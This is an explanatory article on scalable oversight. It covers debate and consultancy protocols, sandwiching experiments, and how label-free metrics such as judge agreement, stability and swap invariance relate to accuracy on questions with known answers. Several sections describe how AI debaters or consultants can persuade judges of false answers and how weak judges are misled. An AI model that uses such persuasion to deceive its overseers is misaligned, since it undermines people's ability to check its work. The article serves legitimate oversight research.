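# Testing Label-Free Metrics for AI Oversight on Questions with Known Answers

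## Judging an overseer when there is no answer key

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. In practice, this mostly means that a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one, judges what a stronger system has produced. When researchers have ground truth, meaning an answer they established without relying on that judge, they can score the judge by counting its correct verdicts. When AI systems advise on a moral dilemma or a government's budget, researchers have no ground truth, so they fall back on label-free metrics. These are scores they can compute without knowing the right answer, such as how often two judges agree. To test whether good scores on these metrics go with good judgement, researchers need questions whose answers they already know.

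### Why the judge is the weaker party

Developers train AI assistants largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward whatever scored well. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people can't, training rewards models for sounding truthful, whether or not they are.

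Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, expected AI to increasingly take on tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably, because AI keeps improving and people's ability to evaluate does not. He hoped that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. For example, a programmer who would never find a subtle bug in a large code base can often confirm it once a model points to the line and names an input that triggers it.

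### Debate and consultancy

In debate, that kind of help comes from an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and now Alaska looks right. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to assess, without surveying every fact about both places. The researchers compare this to Go, where an amateur can get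 a fair idea of which of two professionals is better by watching them play a single game.

All of this depends on the judge and on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggest that debate helps a strong judge go beyond what they could work out alone but magnifies a weak judge's biases. They call the idea of a threshold between strong and weak judges an intuition, and they didn't know which side people fall on. So we should measure the quality of the judge.

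Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced. The judge hears one AI system argue for an answer and can ask it questions. The experimenter assigns the answer at random, so the consultant is wrong half the time. On the vacation question, the judge would talk only to the advocate for Bali, which has no reason to bring up passports. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. It also resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

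### Hiding the answer from the judge

An experiment on judges needs an answer that the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't. Irving and Askell list further conditions. The false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. (Nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw.)

Michael and colleagues met these conditions by hiding a story from the judge. They used questions about old science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions. Each question came with one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters, most of them members of New York University's debate team, could read the story. The judge saw only their arguments and the short verbatim quotes they chose to reveal, which amounted to less than 2% of an average story per round.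 Judges lost a little of their score for each extra round, because an unlimited debate would eventually reveal the whole story. General knowledge helped the judges very little because the stories are fiction. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two protocols, but *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later found a difference with AI debaters on the same kind of question.

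The design is a variant of sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) adapted from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice. The setup simulates future oversight, because the non-experts have a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no sure way to tell when it is wrong.

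In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an existing answer key, which saves a lot of effort. Most later debate experiments do the same. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The participants had to be less capable than the assistant to stand in for overseers who don't know the answers, so Bowman and colleagues left out the one person in each group of five who did much better than the others without help (84% on the exam questions, against 57%).

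Hiding a text from the judge tests only one weakness, missing information. Future overseers may have others, such as weaker reasoning or firm false beliefs, and the results for those are less consistent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing and chose scientific and technological developments that few people know about. They recorded each judge's belief beforehand and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false one. Debate raised the accuracy of human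 judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. For AI judges, the effect ranged from a modest gain to an apparent loss, depending on the model. A judge's accuracy under one kind of weakness is therefore an unreliable guide to its accuracy under another, even when the correct answers are known in both cases.

### Questions without a key

In the same talk, Leike said a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and have some ground truth. These properties are hard to combine because real tasks that people can't evaluate tend to have no known answer. Leike gets around this by taking a real answer from a model, planting a flaw in it, and showing an evaluator either the original or the flawed version. The experimenter then knows which version is worse. Members of his audience pointed out that an evaluator might spot the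 tampering without understanding the flaw.

Planting flaws doesn't help much with questions like these:

- **Moral:** should someone break the law to keep a promise to a friend? Researchers can record what people and models answer, but they have no result to compare the answers with that isn't itself somebody's moral judgement.
- **Policy:** should a government cut fuel taxes this winter? The economy will do something afterwards, but nobody will observe what it would have done under the other choice. Leike himself brought up economic policy as an area where he doubted that we have a good system for telling what is good.
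- **Strategic:** should a laboratory release its next model on the strength of safety research that AI agents carried out? *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes much of that research as "fuzzy" work, without clear criteria for evaluation, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Questions without an answer key may still have right answers. Irving and Askell suggest that we could define the right answer to a question about values as the one a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them. But no experimenter can run that procedure to check an answer.

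### Four scores that need no key

Take a set of N questions with two candidate answers each. If the experimenter has the key, the score that matters is

accuracy = (questions on which the judge picks the true answer) / N

The label-free metrics keep this form and drop the true answer from it.

**Agreement** compares two judges:

agreement = (questions on which both judges pick the same answer) / N

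With more than two judges, the experimenter averages agreement over all pairs. Agreement might track accuracy because judges who reason independently, and are each right more often than not, are more likely to agree on the right answer than on a wrong one. Two judges who guess at random between two answers will still agree half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. To avoid using the answer key to select judges, Khan and colleagues narrowed 30 candidates to 21 based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts.

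**Stability** compares a judge with itself:

stability = (questions on which the judge picks the same answer on both of two identical attempts) / N

If a judge changes its answer when nothing else has changed, one of its two answers is wrong.

**Swap invariance** asks for the same verdict after an exchange that has no bearing on the truth:

swap invariance = (questions on which the judge picks the same answer before and after the swap) / N

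*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) uses swap invariance, which it calls consistency, for AI judges that compare two chatbot replies. A judge passes if it chooses the same answer before and after the swap, so a judge that chooses the first speaker both times fails. In a debate, the experimenter can swap the order in which the judge reads the two debaters, which leaves the arguments unchanged, or swap the sides, so that the system that spoke for Alaska now speaks for Bali, which produces a new debate. A judge may also change its verdict without any swap, so a single before-and-after pair is a noisy measurement. *Language Model Council* (2024) addresses this by collecting ten verdicts in each order and comparing every verdict from one order with every verdict from the other, which gives 100 comparisons for each pair of replies. Swap invariance might track accuracy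 because a verdict that depends on who spoke first depends on something other than the merits.

**Win rate** belongs to a debater, not to a judge. Khan and colleagues define it as how often the judge picks that debater's answer. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, each debater argues both sides:

win rate = ½ × (share of questions won when defending the first answer + share won when defending the second)

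A value above 0.5 means that the debater is more persuasive than its opponent. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, debaters who get better at winning should improve more when arguing the true side than the false side, so the judge should be right more often. Khan and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy rose with persuasiveness in debate and fell with it in consultancy.

### Fit the relationship, then ask whether it travels

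None of these reasons is a proof, and each can fail in an obvious way. For example, judges who share a prejudice will agree even when they are wrong. In 2019, Irving and Askell wanted ways to identify good judges without a source of truth, but noted that researchers would still need one during the experiment to check whether the method works. This gives a two-step procedure.

The experimenter first runs a range of judges or protocols on checkable questions, computes the label-free metric for each, uses the answer key to compute accuracy, and fits the relationship between the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges with a stability of 0.7 are right 60% of the time and judges with a stability of 0.95 are right 80% of the time. The experimenter then takes a judge to uncheckable questions, where only the metric is available. If its stability there is again 0.95, it will be right 80%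 of the time if the relationship transfers to those questions, but fitting it on checkable questions doesn't guarantee that it will. Irving and Askell raise the same worry about the judges themselves. If skill at judging in one field doesn't carry over to other fields, they would have little confidence that it carries over to questions without an independent source of truth.

Khan and colleagues fitted win rate against accuracy on stories with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, where accuracy could not be computed, so they reported win rates. No published study appears to have fitted a label-free metric against judges' accuracy in debates with known answers and then applied the fitted relationship to questions of value.

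## What consistency can prove without labels

Part of the link between label-free metrics and accuracy can be derived without fitting. If a question has a single correct answer, two contradictory verdicts can't both be right, so counting contradictions gives some information about accuracy even on questions we can't check.

### Every conflict contains an error

Take a set of questions with two candidate answers each, and collect two verdicts on every question, either from two judges or from one judge on two attempts. Let d be the disagreement rate, meaning the share of questions on which the two verdicts differ. On those questions one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so the average accuracy there is exactly one half. On the remaining questions the verdicts match, and they are either both right or both wrong. If every matching pair is wrong, the mean accuracy of the two sets of verdicts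 is d/2. If every matching pair is right, it is 1 − d/2. So

d/2 ≤ mean accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

Suppose a judge reads each debate twice, with the debaters in the opposite order the second time, and 20% of its verdicts flip. Then its error rate averaged over both orders is at least 10%. This minimum applies only to the average, because the judge may be right every time in one order and wrong on 20% of the questions in the other. The same minimum holds if the debaters swap sides and debate again, because the correct answer doesn't change.

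Comparing more repeated verdicts at once can prove a higher minimum error rate. If a judge gives ten verdicts on a question and they split seven to three, at least three are wrong, so the error rate is at least 30%. Comparing the same verdicts in pairs would prove a minimum of only 23%, because 21 of the 45 possible pairs conflict and each conflict proves only one of its two verdicts wrong.

With more than two options, only the upper limit still holds. Two conflicting verdicts contain at least one error, so mean accuracy can't exceed 1 − d/2. But on a four-option question both verdicts may be wrong, so the lower limit drops to zero.

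The upper limit on graders' accuracy can be far above their actual accuracy. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses 25 pairs of chatbot replies that GPT-4 and a human panel each graded as a win for one reply, a win for the other, or a tie. The two graders differed on 9 pairs, so their mean accuracy was at most 82%. Measured against a majority vote of human experts, one grader was right 14 times and the other 15, a mean accuracy of 58%. The disagreements also don't show which grader was wrong.

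The same logic applies to different questions when their answers constrain each other. If a judge accepts both that a man was in Paris at noon and that he was in Rome at the same time, at least one verdict is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses such constraints to help estimate how accurate a group of classifiers is.

### What agreement leaves open

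Let s be the share of questions on which both verdicts are wrong. For two-answer questions,

mean error = d/2 + s

*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves this identity. An experimenter can measure d without an answer key, but not s, because two judges who agree may both be right or both be wrong. If the judges agree on 82% of questions, d is 0.18 and their mean accuracy can be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91.

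To narrow that range, the experimenter has to assume something about s. The simplest assumption is that two judges, each with accuracy a on every question, make their errors independently. They are then both right with probability a² and both wrong with probability (1 − a)², which gives

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two judges agree on 82% of questions, their accuracy a could be 0.9, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But a = 0.1 fits equally well, because two judges who are each wrong 90% of the time agree just as often. Choosing 0.9 means assuming that the judges do better than chance and that they are both wrong on only 1% of questions. If they were both wrong on 10%, 82% agreement would imply an accuracy of 81%.

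*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) applied the formula to criminal trials. Researchers had asked the presiding judges how they would have decided each case without a jury. In 290 trials from 2000 and 2001, judge and jury agreed 77% of the time, which puts the jury's accuracy at 87%. In a study of more than 3,500 trials from the 1950s, they agreed 80% of the time, which gives 89%.

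Spencer considers these figures more likely too high than too low, because judge and jury hear the same evidence and misleading testimony can fool both. If this shared exposure added 6.5 percentage points to the agreement rate in the newer trials, the estimate would fall from 87% to 82%. If it added 13.7 points, the estimate would fall to 76%.

The formula can be wrong just because some questions are harder than others, even if the judges have no common source of error. Suppose that two judges are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half, and that they decide independently. Their accuracy is 80%. They agree on all the easy questions and on 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall, so the formula gives an accuracy of 86%.

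*Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) proves a general version of this for classifiers. If two verdicts come from independent runs of the same process and disagree at rate d, the error rate lies between (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 and (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2. At d = 0.18, the error rate is between 10% and 90%, so the 90% accuracy that the independence formula gives is an upper bound. The bounds apply to an AI judge that answers the same prompt twice, if nothing carries over between the attempts. The paper also notes that a classifier that always outputs the same label never disagrees with itself, however often it is wrong.

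*Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) also shows that agreement gives a direct estimate of accuracy for some rating processes and only an upper limit for others. Using more judges still requires assumptions. Statistical models that infer the true answers from several raters, such as the one in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), often also assume that the raters' errors are independent.

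### The limit for graded scores

Judges often give scores instead of verdicts, for example from 1 to 10. The usual measure of consistency is then reliability, the correlation r between two sets of scores for the same answers. Reliability differs from agreement, and *Interobserver Agreement, Reliability, and Generalizability of Data Collected in Observational Studies* (Mitchell, 1979) treats the two separately. Suppose two judges each score 100 answers, giving 98 of them a 7 and the other two an 8, but choose different answers for the 8s. They agree on 96% of the answers, yet their scores have a correlation of about zero.

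Reliability limits validity, which here means the correlation between the scores and the true quality of the answers. Think of each score as the sum of a stable part, which is the average score the judge would give that answer over many attempts, and noise. Assume that the noise has the same spread on both attempts and that it is unrelated to the stable part, to the true quality, and to the noise on the other attempt. Then r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part. Only the stable part can track true quality, and the noise dilutes that correlation by a factor of √r:

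validity = √r × (correlation of the stable part with true quality) ≤ √r

A judge with a reliability of 0.64 therefore can't have a validity above 0.8, and a reliability of 0.81 allows at most 0.9. Neither reliability figure sets a useful lower limit on validity. A judge who consistently scores longer answers higher may have a reliability near 1 and a validity of zero. Averaging over many attempts removes noise and so raises the maximum possible validity, but it doesn't remove a preference for length.

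The limit depends on assumptions about noise. If both attempts share noise, for example because the judge reads the answers in the same order each time, the measured r is too high and √r is a looser ceiling than necessary. If the noise on one attempt tends to cancel the noise on the other, the measured r is too low and the true validity can exceed √r.

### When two runs disagree as often as they err

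Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a setting in which disagreement gives the error rate itself. They trained pairs of image classifiers and measured how often the two classifiers in a pair labeled new pictures differently. They compared this rate with the test error, the share of new pictures that a classifier labels wrongly. If both classifiers have a test error of e, they could in principle disagree on anywhere from none of the pictures to a share of 2e.

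In practice, test error and the disagreement rate nearly matched. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, pairs of classifiers that trained on the same pictures but started from different random values had an average test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of new pictures. When the two classifiers also trained on separate sets of pictures, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

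Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. If many separately trained copies of the classifier vote on each picture's label, their votes are calibrated when the share for each label matches how often that label is correct. For example, among pictures that 90% of the copies label "dog" and 10% label "cat", 90% must really show dogs. Two random copies disagree on such a picture with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A random copy is wrong about 10% of the dogs and 90% of the cats, so its error rate is also 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. With two labels, both rates are 2q(1 − q) for any vote share q, so they are also equal across all pictures. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to more labels.

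So 82% agreement implies 82% accuracy here, while the independence formula gave 90%. That formula assumes the judges are 90% accurate on every question. In the calibrated example, the copies are 90% accurate on nine-tenths of the pictures and 10% accurate on the rest, where most of them make the same mistake.

The result also holds for two randomly sampled answers from a single calibrated classifier. For an AI judge, this would make stability equal accuracy on average, but only if the judge changes its verdict as often as it is wrong. A judge that accepts a persuasive false argument on every attempt is stable but wrong, so its verdicts aren't calibrated.

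Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and test error can't exceed a measure of calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap was 1 to 3 percentage points and the limit was 4 to 10. But computing the limit requires labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular because anyone who has the labels to check calibration could measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after seeing a draft of the critique.

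The alternative is to check calibration on labelled data and assume that it holds elsewhere. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and running them on new CIFAR-10 pictures and on CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same categories from another source. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose on both sets, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, so it fails where an overseer would most need it. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal accept that pattern but conclude that calibration doesn't explain it.

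Jiang and colleagues had also trained classifiers on images in one style (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the other styles. For classifiers pretrained on a large general image collection, disagreement roughly matched test error except in three cases, which nobody could have identified without labels: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

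### Which results need a correct answer

Disagreement and reliability can be computed even for questions that have no correct answer, but inferring accuracy from them requires one. The upper limit of 1 − d/2 assumes that no question has two acceptable answers, and the lower limit of d/2 also assumes that one of the two candidates is correct. The limit on validity requires a true score for each answer, and the calibration result requires a true label. The independence formula also requires a correct answer, but if two judges agree on 82% of a set of questions that have none, it still gives a meaningless accuracy of 0.9.

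Disagreement proves less when some questions lack a single right answer. Suppose 20% of a judge's verdicts flip after a swap and 20% of the questions have no single right answer. All the flips may be on those questions, so they don't prove any error.

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out this trade-off for courts that assign each case to one judge at random. One of his examples is a court of seven judges who rule for one side in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of their cases. If every case has one right answer, there is a single correct rate, and each judge's error rate is at least the gap between their own rate and the correct one. The lowest possible average error rate is about 13%, which requires the correct rate to be the median, 30%. If the law leaves a quarter of the cases open, Fischman's formula puts the minimum at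 about 4%. If it leaves half open, the judges may never have made an error.

Even when a correct answer exists, judges may agree on a different one. Spencer distinguishes the verdict the law requires on the evidence from the verdict an observer with perfect information would reach. A judge and jury who hear the same weak evidence may agree that a guilty defendant should be acquitted, and both are correct in the first sense. Likewise, two judges of a debate may agree on the false answer because the honest debater left out the decisive quote.

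## How to test a label-free metric against known answers

Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be, but the limits are usually too wide to be useful. To find out where accuracy falls between them, an experimenter has to run the judges on checkable questions and compare their verdicts with the key. For debates, the study would go like this:

1. Choose checkable questions that the judge can't already answer.
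2. Write down the protocols, the prompts and the formula for the metric.
3. Run the debates, collect the verdicts and compute the metric while the answer key stays closed.
4. Open the key for some of the questions and fit the relationship between the metric and accuracy.
5. Predict accuracy on the remaining questions, then open the key for those and compare.

The order matters because anyone who sees the labels early can adjust the metric, even without meaning to, until it seems to work.

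### Questions the judge can't already answer

A judge who knows the answers will score well whatever the debaters argue, so the experimenter should also ask for a verdict before the debate. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debate and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy only to 96%. A metric may track accuracy on such questions just because a judge is consistent about things it remembers, which is weak evidence that the metric would work on questions where the judge depends on the debaters.

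Carro and colleagues made AI judges start out wrong by writing a false general belief into their standing instructions for half of the verdicts. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time with a false belief and 91% with a true one. This method balances the sample but would spoil a test of agreement, because giving two judges the same false instruction makes them agree on the false answer. Carro and colleagues suspect that some of their results reflect how models follow conflicting instructions. Their human judges didn't need the instruction, because many of them already held the false belief. Hiding a text from the judge also avoids the problem.

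The answer key also has to be correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) surveyed the available test sets and found most of them either too easy for current models or full of labelling errors. They chose competitive programming problems, where test cases check each solution, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with one exact answer each. But when they ran debates on a different set of programming problems, the transcripts showed that some test cases didn't match the problem descriptions.

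A judge should also have no shortcut to the answer key. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which covers AI judges in general and not debates, reports that scorers blind to the quality in question still matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) tried to close one such shortcut by having a model write plausible wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and telling it to remove any stylistic clues that they were wrong.

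Some checkable questions also resemble the policy questions that an overseer will eventually face. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses claims about COVID-19 treatments and transmission, which people dispute even though the facts are established. It balances true and false claims, so a judge can't do well by always believing or always doubting them.

### Fix the set-up before opening the key

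Small choices in the set-up can change the result a lot. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming experiments, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 percentage points on their main score. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the lead shrank to 7.3 points, mostly because consultancy did better. An experimenter who chooses the prompt after seeing the labels is partly choosing the result. The same is true of choosing the number of rounds, the length of the speeches, the order of the speakers or the treatment of invalid verdicts.

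Filters must also stay the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), an AI judge scores each side of a debate on six criteria, such as evidence and responsiveness, and a debate passes only if both sides score at least 27 out of 30. This filter needs no answer key, so it also works on questions whose answers can't be checked. If the experimenter fits the relationship only on debates that pass, the same filter has to be applied to those questions later.

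The experimenter then splits the questions into one part for fitting and one for testing. Khan and colleagues also kept separate question sets. Related questions should stay in the same part. Carro and colleagues wrote ten questions on each of ten topics, so a random split would put questions about supersonic aircraft in both parts, and the test would partly repeat the fit. Splitting by topic avoids this.

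### Accuracy or the agent score difference

Judge accuracy is a flawed target for a label-free metric to predict because it depends on how often the AI systems argue for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

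They propose the agent score difference instead. The experimenter runs the protocol on each question with the AI system arguing for the true answer, and again with it arguing for the false one. Let p_true be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the case for it, and p_false the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the case for that. Then

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

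If the judge believes the honest system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so an AI system gains nothing by telling the truth. A negative value means that the system does better by lying.

The logarithmic version of the metric becomes infinite when a judge gives a probability of zero, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors instead. It simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), which runs from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and the order of speaking, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, so honesty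 had a smaller advantage after consultancy than with no conversation.

Accuracy and the agent score difference are more closely related than they look. If a consultant argues each side once, the judge's average probability for the truth is (p_true + 1 − p_false)/2, which equals one half plus a quarter of the squared-error version of the agent score difference. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, this average is 0.6. The same formula holds for a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, where both runs produce the same transcript. The choice of target therefore matters most when the AI systems choose their own sides, because accuracy then depends on both the quality of the oversight and the current honesty of the models. An overseer needs accuracy to judge how far to trust today's verdicts, and the agent score difference to choose a protocol for training.

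When a judge marks a single proposed answer as correct or incorrect, accuracy can also give a high score to a judge who approves everything. One of Elasky and colleagues' models solved 74% of its programming problems, so a judge who approved all its answers would be right about 74% of the time. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on the correct and the incorrect answers and averages the two. The judge who approves everything gets 0.85 on the correct answers and zero on the incorrect ones, for an average of 0.43.

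### Measuring how well the metric predicts

**Rank correlation** suits a comparison of several judges or protocols. The experimenter ranks them by the metric and again by accuracy. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four judges appear in the same order on both lists, except that the top two are swapped. The sum of d² is 2, and the correlation is 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. The correlation depends only on order, so it can be perfect even if the fitted relationship predicts 80% accuracy for a judge who is right 60% of the time. The experimenter should report the gap between predicted and actual accuracy separately.

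**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits single verdicts because each is either right or wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher value of the metric than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless metric scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

**Error rate against coverage** is closest to how an overseer would use the metric. The overseer keeps only the verdicts above some threshold, and coverage is the share that remains. Carro and colleagues did this with their human judges' confidence after a debate, rated from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. That is about 60 verdicts, so the 75% has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The overseer would also need some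 other way to decide the remaining 72% of questions.

### Ranking questions, judges and protocols

A metric can rank questions judged under one protocol, judges who decide the same questions, or protocols. A metric that ranks one of these well may rank another in reverse order.

In this example with invented numbers, judges A and B hear the same debates and consultancies, and the experimenter scores judge A's verdicts.

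| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which A and B agree | 80% | 95% |
| A's accuracy when they agree | 80% | 62% |
| A's accuracy when they disagree | 55% | 50% |
| A's overall accuracy | 75% | 61% |

Judge A's overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.75 in debate and 0.95 × 0.62 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.61 in consultancy. Within each protocol, judge A is right more often when judge B agrees. But consultancy, which has more agreement, is 14 points less accurate than debate. This could happen if both judges in a consultancy read the same one-sided case and it persuades them whether or not it is true.

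Mixing the protocols would hide the problem. With 100 questions from each, judge A is right on 70% of the questions with agreement and 54% of those without, so agreement still seems to indicate a correct answer. The AUROC within each protocol is more informative. It is 0.61 for debate, but for consultancy it is 0.51, barely better than chance.

The confidence of Carro and colleagues' human judges showed the same pattern. After debates, more confident verdicts were more often right. But judges were more confident on average after consultancy (73) than after debate (68), and less accurate (49% versus 58%). With 80 judges in one group and 92 in the other, the difference in accuracy could be chance. The rise in confidence during consultancy, from 57 to 73, was much too large to be chance, and it came with no gain in accuracy.

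A protocol can also force judges to agree. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus after a debate, the accuracy of the panels' decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Because these judges had to agree, measuring agreement after the discussion would rank this protocol above one with independent votes, whose accuracy ended at 53.8%.

Ranking judges by consistency can fail in a similar way. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small AI judges that scored every response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores for 97.3% of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores tracked human ratings less well. This shows that the more stable judge isn't always the better one, though two judges are too few to establish a trend.

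*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) attributes inconsistent verdicts mostly to pairs of answers that are close in quality, where a well-calibrated judge should often waver. A flipped verdict may therefore be better evidence of a hard question than of a bad judge. Even a correct ranking of judges may not hold on other test sets, since *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that models moved by as many as 14 places from one set to another.

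We also can't assume that a label-free metric ranks questions correctly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studies AI judges that decide whether an attack got a model to misbehave. Across 100 kinds of misbehaviour, the judges' agreement was not clearly related to their accuracy.

### What can spoil the result

**Metrics at their ceiling.** A metric that hardly varies can't rank anything. Carro and colleagues ran their commercial AI judges at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats its most likely output, so stability would be close to 100% for all of these judges, whether or not their answers were right. Anyone testing stability has to allow some randomness, and should check on a few pilot questions that the metric varies before paying for the full study.

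**Repeated questions.** Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, but on only 100 questions. A debate that misleads a judge once will probably mislead the same judge again, and similar judges too, so those verdicts aren't independent evidence. With m verdicts on each question and a correlation of c between their errors, N verdicts carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones. For 100 questions with ten verdicts each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 180 independent ones.

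Carro and colleagues allowed for this in their tests of AI panels by treating all verdicts on a question as one cluster. They counted the net change in correct answers within each cluster, then randomly flipped the signs of whole clusters many times, recalculating the total each time. If the real total is larger than nearly all of the recalculated totals, chance is an unlikely explanation.

**Tuning on the test labels.** An experimenter may try several versions of a metric, several thresholds and several ways to handle ties. If 20 independent versions are all useless, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Carro et al. and Elasky et al. both correct for this with the Holm method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. The correction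 covers only the tests that the experimenter reports, which is another reason to write down the tests in advance and use the held-out labels only once.

With only a few judges or protocols, a correlation between the metric and accuracy has to be strong to be statistically significant. With eight protocols, it has to exceed about 0.71 to reach the 5% level, and a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74. With five, the ordinary correlation has to exceed 0.88, and the rankings by metric and by accuracy have to match perfectly.

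Collecting more verdicts doesn't make up for having few models to compare. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to AI models across nine tasks, but their comparison of persuasiveness with judge accuracy includes only five debaters. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures accuracy, position flips and correlated errors in eight AI judges. Four are different sizes of Qwen3 and four are versions of MiniMax-M2, so the study may have fewer than eight independent judges.

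Small variations on a protocol add little to the test. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested ten protocols, but four were versions of debate and four were versions of consultancy, and scores within each group were nearly equal. A strong correlation across the ten would mostly show that the metric distinguishes debate from consultancy.

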